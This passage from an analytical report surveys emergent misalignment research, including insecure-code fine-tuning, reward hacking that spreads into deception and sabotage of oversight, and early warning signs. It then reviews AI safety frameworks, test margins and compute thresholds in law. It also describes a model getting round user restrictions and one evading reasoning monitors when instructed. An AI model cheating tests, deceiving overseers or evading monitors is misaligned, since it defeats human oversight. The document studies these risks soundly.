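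The same model was better at finishing difficult tasks without help. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports Jain's explanation that it had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The two may be connected, because an agent that keeps trying when blocked will complete more tasks but also get round more restrictions that its user meant to keep.

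No simple rule would have predicted this sequence. A forecaster who extended the improvement from Sol to GPT-6 Astra would have expected GPT-6.1 Astra to behave at least as well. The assumption that more capable models always behave worse would have been right about GPT-6.1 Astra but wrong about most of OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra's better conduct to changes throughout its training, from the choice of text to the grading of answers, and even fine-tuning on a narrow task can change how a model behaves on other tasks. Outsiders seldom learn of such training changes before a release.

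The Hugging Face incident helped OpenAI decide what kind of misconduct to test for, but the company could not use it to predict how often the next model would misbehave. OpenAI learned that by testing the new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before it could cause any publicly recorded harm.

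## Misconduct that spread suddenly during training

Further training can make a model's conduct much worse, even in situations the training didn't cover. Researchers call this "emergent misalignment": a narrow fault, such as writing unsafe code, unexpectedly generalises into harmful or deceptive behaviour in unrelated situations, which the developer didn't intend. The change can be gradual and doesn't require a larger model, so developers can't foresee it from scaling curves.

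### Unsafe code and unrelated questions

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an unmentioned security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. These included talk of taking over the world and of being willing to hurt people, although nothing of the kind appeared in the training examples.

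*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance by the same team. The lower figure is the better guide to how far the misconduct had spread. Neither figure measures how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because many of the questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, invite revealing answers.

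*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls. Neither training on secure code nor training on insecure code presented as educational material had this effect. The second control is more informative because the code was still unsafe and only the apparent reason for writing it had changed. The model seems to have learned from what writing insecure code implied about the author, not just from the flaws in the code. Of the models Betley's team tested, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B showed the strongest effects.

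*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same result from training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. The researchers also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a number for each answer, rather than written examples that might carry traces of the malicious instructions used to produce them. They suspect that the training activates a malicious character the model already learned from its original training text.

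*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) gives a possible reason for the spread. It found that a model reaches a lower loss by becoming generally misaligned than by misbehaving on only one subject, and that general misalignment holds up better under small changes to the model. Training therefore tends to produce general misalignment unless developers add a rule against it.

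Models may become misaligned without malicious training data. *Position* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on odd but harmless preferences. Among coherent answers, 5.9% counted as misaligned for a model trained on unusual aesthetic tastes, and 4.5% for one trained on a taste for toilet humour. The figure was 4.0% in an earlier experiment with deliberately misaligned code. A developer who screened training data only for malicious content would miss this risk.

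### What jumped and what moved gradually

Turner and colleagues (2025) reported a sharp transition during this kind of training. In their simplified set-up, they left the original model unchanged and trained only a tiny addition to it, called an adapter. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) explains that Turner's team tracked the adapter by comparing the direction of its previous five training steps with that of the next five. A spike in this measure means that the direction of learning has changed sharply. The reported jump was therefore in a direction inside the adapter, which is not the same as a jump in the number of harmful answers.

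Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, training it on risky financial advice. The model became misaligned, and the adapter's direction changed sharply at about step 200, but not at the same time as harmful answers increased. In later rounds of training, the direction kept shifting back and forth whether the model's behavior was improving or getting worse. On this evidence, a sharp change in the adapter's direction is not a reliable warning of misalignment.

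According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that only about 3% of the change in behaviour concerned alignment, and that alignment got worse last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. Someone who tracked the total change in behaviour would have seen a large shift early in training and hardly noticed when the answers turned harmful.

Schreiber and Goldstein found a similar delay when they tested checkpoints of twelve open models. They trained each model once on insecure code and once on secure code, and looked for when the two versions' conduct differed significantly. In the seven runs that became misaligned, the model had learned 93% of the coding task on average by that point. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference stayed near zero until step 8 of 40 and then grew sharply. A developer could often prevent the misconduct by stopping training early,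 but one who tested the model as soon as it had learned the task and then kept training would have been falsely reassured.

The delay depends on the subject of the training data. When the researchers trained models on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared after 39% of the training progress, and no model could learn the task well without becoming misaligned. Their test questions were partly about safety and harm, so bad medical advice was already close to what they were measuring.

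Other results look more gradual. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that in most cases misalignment rose by about the same amount each time the training loss halved. This could be consistent with a late onset, because the loss can keep halving after the model has nearly mastered the task. But the two studies used different models and mostly different data, so nobody has shown that this explains the difference in their results.

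The usual way of counting misaligned answers can also make a gradual change look sudden. Another model scores each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and a coherent answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30. In the invented example below, the average score falls by 15 points at every checkpoint, and about two-thirds of the answers score within 15 points of the average.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
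|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alignment score | 90 | 75 | 60 | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| Answers that count as misaligned | almost 0% | 0.1% | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% |

Someone who looked only at the last row would see little change until the fourth checkpoint. A cut-off cannot explain the sharp change in DeepSeek-V3.1, because Schreiber and Goldstein compared average scores without using one.

### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

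In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means earning a reward by cheating instead of doing the task. A model writing code might make its program quit before the tests run, so that no test fails.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of AISI, describes Anthropic's method. Anthropic first told a model about several ways to cheat, either in its prompt or by training it on invented articles about them. Anthropic then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from its own production training, where these cheats worked. In tests unrelated to those tasks, models that had learned to cheat also cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and acted to undermine human oversight.

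Anthropic could largely prevent the spread by telling models in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The models still learned to cheat, but their conduct elsewhere did not get worse in the same way. Researchers call this "inoculation prompting". It resembles Betley's control with educational code, since in both cases the model did the same thing for a more innocent reason.

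Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, obtained both results with Llama 3.3, a public model with 70 billion parameters. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which the model could pass only by cheating. Wider misconduct rose as the model began to cheat. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, and it stayed almost as low when the prompt permitted cheating.

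Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model permission to cheat in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke well of cheating, even when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, it scored higher for misconduct (0.37 to 0.55) than models that had not seen the documents (0.25 to 0.36). Anyone who had questioned the model about its attitude to cheating would have expected it to score lower.

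### Artificial set-ups and uneven replications

A common objection is that researchers built these experiments to produce the effect. *Countdown-Code* (2026) notes that earlier demonstrations of reward hacking typically relied on artificial help, such as prompting models to cheat. Anthropic used real coding tasks but had planted the knowledge of how to cheat. Such experiments show that misconduct can spread, but they provide little evidence of how often it would in ordinary training.

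Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied reward hacking on real coding tasks. They found more deception and more sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment, a narrower effect than Anthropic found. The result is still concerning because a model that deceives its overseers can hide its other faults.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had posted on a question-and-answer site, rather than on machine-written examples. Training on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment. Training on the most upvoted answers also caused it, though to a lesser extent, which suggests that some of the damage came from fine-tuning itself and not from bad content.

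Replications have varied. Golechha and colleagues repeated Anthropic's experiment with four public models. All of them learned to cheat when the prompt described how, but the wider misconduct was inconsistent. In two runs of one small model, Olmo 7B, that differed only in their random seed, the rates were as follows:

| Test | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Betley's questions | 2.5% | 3.5% |
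| A chance to gain by framing a colleague | 65% | 39% |
| Average of six tests | 12.8% | 10.0% |

The average hides how badly the model behaved in one situation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) criticizes single misalignment rates in general for the same reason, and adds that they depend on the judge, the cut-off and the choice of questions.

Golechha and colleagues also did not confirm that permission to cheat prevents the spread. In two of their tests, models given this permission had some of the highest rates of misalignment. But their experiment was a weak check because it used a training setting that they later suspected of suppressing misalignment in every condition.

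The insecure-code result also varies between models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but of the twelve open models they tested, only two became misaligned in both runs, and three more did in one. The two that became misaligned in both runs had 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, so a laboratory that tried insecure code only on small models might have concluded that it was harmless. Smaller models can still be affected, however. Betley's team saw a strong effect in a model with 32 billion parameters, and reckless medical advice affected all twelve open models.

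Apparent cures can also mislead. Rao and colleagues at first found that about 40 examples of good financial advice restored a misaligned model and protected it against a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the protection disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths.

### How much warning the cheating gave

Cheating on a coding test does little damage, and developers can often see it by reading the program. METR reported in June 2025 that leading models were cheating this way, five months before Anthropic published its paper. In these experiments, a small and visible harm did come with a larger one, so a developer who treated cheating as a nuisance would have ignored a useful sign.

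The amount of cheating was a poor predictor of how models would behave in other situations. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, cheating rates reached about 100% both with and without the invented documents, but the models that had read the documents behaved worse elsewhere. Models given permission to cheat also learned to do it, yet their other conduct barely changed. Forecasting the wider misconduct would have required knowing how the training had presented cheating to the model, which an incident report would probably not mention.

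The sign also came late. Jose and Stastny saw cheating and wider misconduct rise together. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found an earlier one by showing a model fixed examples of cheating throughout its training. At each checkpoint they asked whether the program really solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and how it got past them. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, these abilities developed in order:

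| Development | Training step |
|---|---|
| Judges whether a program is correct | 27 |
| Predicts whether the tests will accept it | 47 |
| Explains how a cheat works | 103 |
| Cheats in at least 25% of attempts | 164 |

A combined score for the three abilities passed 35% about 40 steps before frequent cheating began and about 45 steps before misconduct rose on Betley's questions. Frequent cheating thus began only about five steps before the wider misconduct. The combined score was most useful while the model still rarely cheated. Among checkpoints that cheated less than 5% of the time, those with a low score cheated 5% of the time 20 steps later, while those with a high score cheated 37% of the time. The researchers chose the 35% threshold after seeing the results, although nearby thresholds gave the same order of events. They also already knew which cheats to ask about.

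Other early signs depend on the kind of training. *Emergent Misalignment*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, tested a small Qwen model at every checkpoint and found that training on medical data made the model invent facts before it became malicious. Wang and colleagues sometimes detected a "toxic persona" pattern inside a model before their ordinary tests showed any misalignment.

Beigi and colleagues also tested what happens after a developer fixes the problem. When they replaced the faulty tests with sound ones, the model's rate of cheating fell from 40% to 3%, but its combined score hardly changed. They brought back the faulty tests 80 steps later. The model had rarely cheated just before then, but within 22 steps it was cheating in a quarter of its attempts. It had originally taken 164 steps to reach that rate.

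## How safety frameworks and laws allow for sudden gains

A developer who tested the cheating model in Beigi and colleagues' experiment only every 100 training steps could have found no cheating at one test and an established habit of it at the next. AI companies face the same problem with dangerous abilities, because thorough tests take too long to run continuously. Their safety frameworks tie safeguards to what a model can do, so they depend on an assumption about how much an ability can grow between tests.

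### Test intervals and safety margins

The frameworks have typically worked like this:

1. The company decides what level of an ability would be dangerous without stronger safeguards.
2. It sets a warning level below the dangerous one.
3. It tests its models at fixed intervals of time or computation.
4. If a model reaches the warning level, the company strengthens its safeguards or stops training.

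A warning level fails if a model tests just below it and passes the dangerous level before the next test. The gap between the two levels must therefore be at least as large as the growth between tests. An ability that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t months. With a four-month doubling time and six months between tests, that factor is 2^1.5, or about 2.8.

Suppose that a model with a 20-hour time horizon for hacking would be dangerous. The table shows the highest safe warning level for different doubling times and intervals.

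| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Warning level | Growth in 6 months | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.3 times | 15 hours | 1.7 times | 12 hours |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 12 hours | 2.8 times | 7 hours |
| 2 months | 2.8 times | 7 hours | 8 times | 2.5 hours |

These figures assume perfect tests and an instant response. If the company needs a month to run the tests and act on them, the 7 hours fall to about 6. If the tests also miss half of what the model can do, they fall to 3. A low warning level will also cause false alarms from models that are still harmless.

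In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective computation, and also every three months. Effective computation counts improvements in training methods as if they were extra computation. Anthropic aimed to set its warning levels a factor of six in effective computation below the dangerous levels, so that training could continue while staff ran the tests.

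The test for autonomous replication used tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the warning level if it passed half the tasks. A model with a 7% chance of success on each try would pass about half the tasks, so it would reach the warning level while still failing most of its tries.

If each doubling of effective computation tripled the model's odds of success, its success rate would rise from 7% to 39% after a fourfold increase and to 55% after a sixfold one. The sixfold margin would leave time to react if a 55% success rate was still tolerable. Claude's odds of completing Palisade's replication test rose more than twentyfold between two releases three months apart. On this hypothetical curve, a rise that large would take about a sevenfold increase in effective computation, slightly more than the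 margin.

### Longer intervals during faster growth

In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the sixfold margin. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in the changelog that the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. It also says the science of testing was too immature for the company to predict how large a margin it needed.

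Anthropic's page on the policy's history (2026) includes a review of the company's first year under the policy. One round of tests was three days late, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. The company thought this posed minimal risk while capabilities improved "more smoothly with scale", but said it might need quantitative predictions in the future.

The change came when AI progress appeared to be speeding up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on its index of general capability began to grow 90% faster in April 2024. If an ability's doubling time falls from eight months to four while the test interval rises from three months to six, the ability grows 2.8-fold between tests instead of 1.3-fold. A careful test every six months may still catch more than a hasty one every three, but it needs a wider margin,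 and Anthropic had just given up its fixed margin.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July has no fixed computation interval. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and must publish a separate analysis in two cases:

- It releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed.
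- It determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

These extra analyses suit sudden gains better than a fixed schedule does, because a large jump triggers one immediately. But the 30 days begin when Anthropic recognises the danger, which may be long after the ability appears. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

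The rewrite also separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the first policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, but it now promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead. Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace of AI development.

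*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomes the added transparency and favours honesty about constraints over promises that a company won't keep. It also warns that the new system relies largely on Anthropic's own reporting and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments. Some critics felt misled. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees describing the old policy as an explicit commitment. The version on the Effective Altruism Forum, a personal defence of the rewrite, responds that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy.

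### Replication and persuasion lose their place

Anthropic originally made autonomous replication one of the triggers for stronger safeguards. In 2024 it turned the trigger into a "checkpoint", which prompted more tests and faster preparation but no automatic change in safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original trigger while still learning about the threats, and now thought that replication at that level did not justify the stronger standard. According to Air and colleagues, the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy dropped replication from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI had already moved replication to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

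Anthropic dropped the threshold in the same month that it released Claude Opus 4.6, the most successful model in Palisade's test. The company may still be right about the danger, since Palisade's servers were easy targets and a copy that defenders can quickly remove does little harm. But replication is close to all-or-nothing, so an early warning level is especially important for it. A company can decide that an ability doesn't yet require stronger safeguards and still commit to testing it regularly.

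OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Under the revised framework, a tracked risk must, among other criteria, threaten harm that is immediate or impossible to remedy. The decision is easier to defend for persuasion than it would be for hacking, because persuasion usually harms one person at a time.

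The persuasion experiments are still a reason to test every release, because new post-training made GPT-4o more persuasive without any apparent increase in scale. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories to always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed the code, so it has to assess manipulation in Europe even though its own framework no longer tracks it.

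### GPT-6 Astra reaches "Critical"

OpenAI's framework has two main levels of danger. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. For hacking, a model reaches the Critical level if, with suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

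In August 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because it reached the Critical level in safety tests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of the previous model built for security professionals, had reached only the High level. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with stronger protections against misuse and a system that monitors the model whenever it uses tools.

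The framework helped OpenAI recognise the danger before the public had access to Astra, but it gave less warning inside the company. In Astra's system card, OpenAI says that after deciding the model might reach Critical, it paused any work with it that did not meet the new safeguards, so Astra was already in use when the stricter rules took effect. A model that can break into well-protected systems could do damage from inside a laboratory, so testing it before release may still be too late to prevent harm.

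One of the safeguards also became less reliable as hacking ability rose. OpenAI monitors the reasoning that a model writes before acting, and Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded. A developer that based its safety margin on hacking tests alone would not allow for this, because it would be assuming that the safeguards stay as strong as they were at the last test.

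### Computation thresholds in law

Lawmakers cannot easily write a test of hacking ability into a statute, so they have used training computation instead. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can partly check it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish safety information when they release such a model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk.

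Both thresholds assume that dangerous abilities require a lot of computation. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, adds that this figure includes post-training. A reply to the post points out that the statement covers only "most" models, so the largest ones may have used more.

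Anthropic probably remains covered by SB 53 as long as one of its models is above the threshold. But the duty to publish safety information on release applies only to models above the threshold, so it might not cover a strong model trained with less computation. More strong models will fall below the threshold if training methods keep improving. If reaching the same ability each year takes a third as much computation as the year before, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 10^25 in two years. It would then be below California's threshold and close to Europe's.

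backslashN argues that this is also bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computer clusters. If a dangerous model needs less computation, someone could train it on a cluster too small for inspectors to watch. Lower thresholds would delay the problem but bring in more developers whose models are harmless.

The European code relies less on computation once a model is covered. Signatories must define levels of risk based on what a model can do, leave a safety margin for improvements after the test and for abilities the test missed, and run lighter tests at chosen points between full ones. For their most capable models, they must generally update their report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months. The code doesn't set the size of the margin, so its protection depends on whether companies and regulators assume a realistic rate of growth.

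### Limits on the pace of development

A company that can't test more often or widen its margin can limit how much its models improve between tests. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on a model's loss. No company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss reflects better training methods as well as extra computation, so limits based on it avoid the main weakness of the legal thresholds.

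In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), agrees that loss helps forecast a model's strength after its first phase of training. But loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model afterwards. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ in hacking ability, and a company could stay below the limit while its models became more dangerous.

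Kaplan also published results for three unreleased models. According to 机器之心, the November model scored markedly higher for overall capability than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had just paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. But if development continues during the pause, the public will see a larger jump when releases resume.

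In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits, and outside evaluators working inside companies, and would limit the speed of development to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. If AI did take over, it could advance much further within any fixed interval between assessments. Anthropic's policy gives an example in which effective computation normally grows ninefold a year, but grows 81-fold if AI doubles the rate of progress. A fourfold increase would then take less than four months instead of almost eight.

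Outsiders would have trouble seeing such a change begin. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an unusually open review of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### Acting before the evidence is clear

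Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Frameworks with warning levels were meant to ease this dilemma by having companies agree in advance what evidence should trigger action, so they would not have to wait for a disaster.

Anthropic found this harder than it expected. Anthropic (2026), explaining the February rewrite, describes a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. If an ability doubles every four months, the model tested in a six-month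 study has about a third of the ability of the newest one by the time the study ends.

Anthropic introduced the stronger safeguards anyway, which was a reasonable response to its own uncertainty. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the ambiguous result gave them only a weak reason to do so. A sudden gain could produce clearer evidence but leave less time to act on it.

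Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put less weight on identifying the moment when AI becomes dangerous. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They also call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

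Resilience helps when gains are hard to predict, because a well-secured hospital is safer whether hacking ability grows smoothly or jumps. Most of the attacks in autumn 2026 relied on familiar weaknesses, which supports this. But criminals adopted ARTEX faster than many of their victims fixed those weaknesses, which shows the problem with relying on slow adoption. Slow organisational change can delay AI's benefits and some of its harms, but it also delays the defences.
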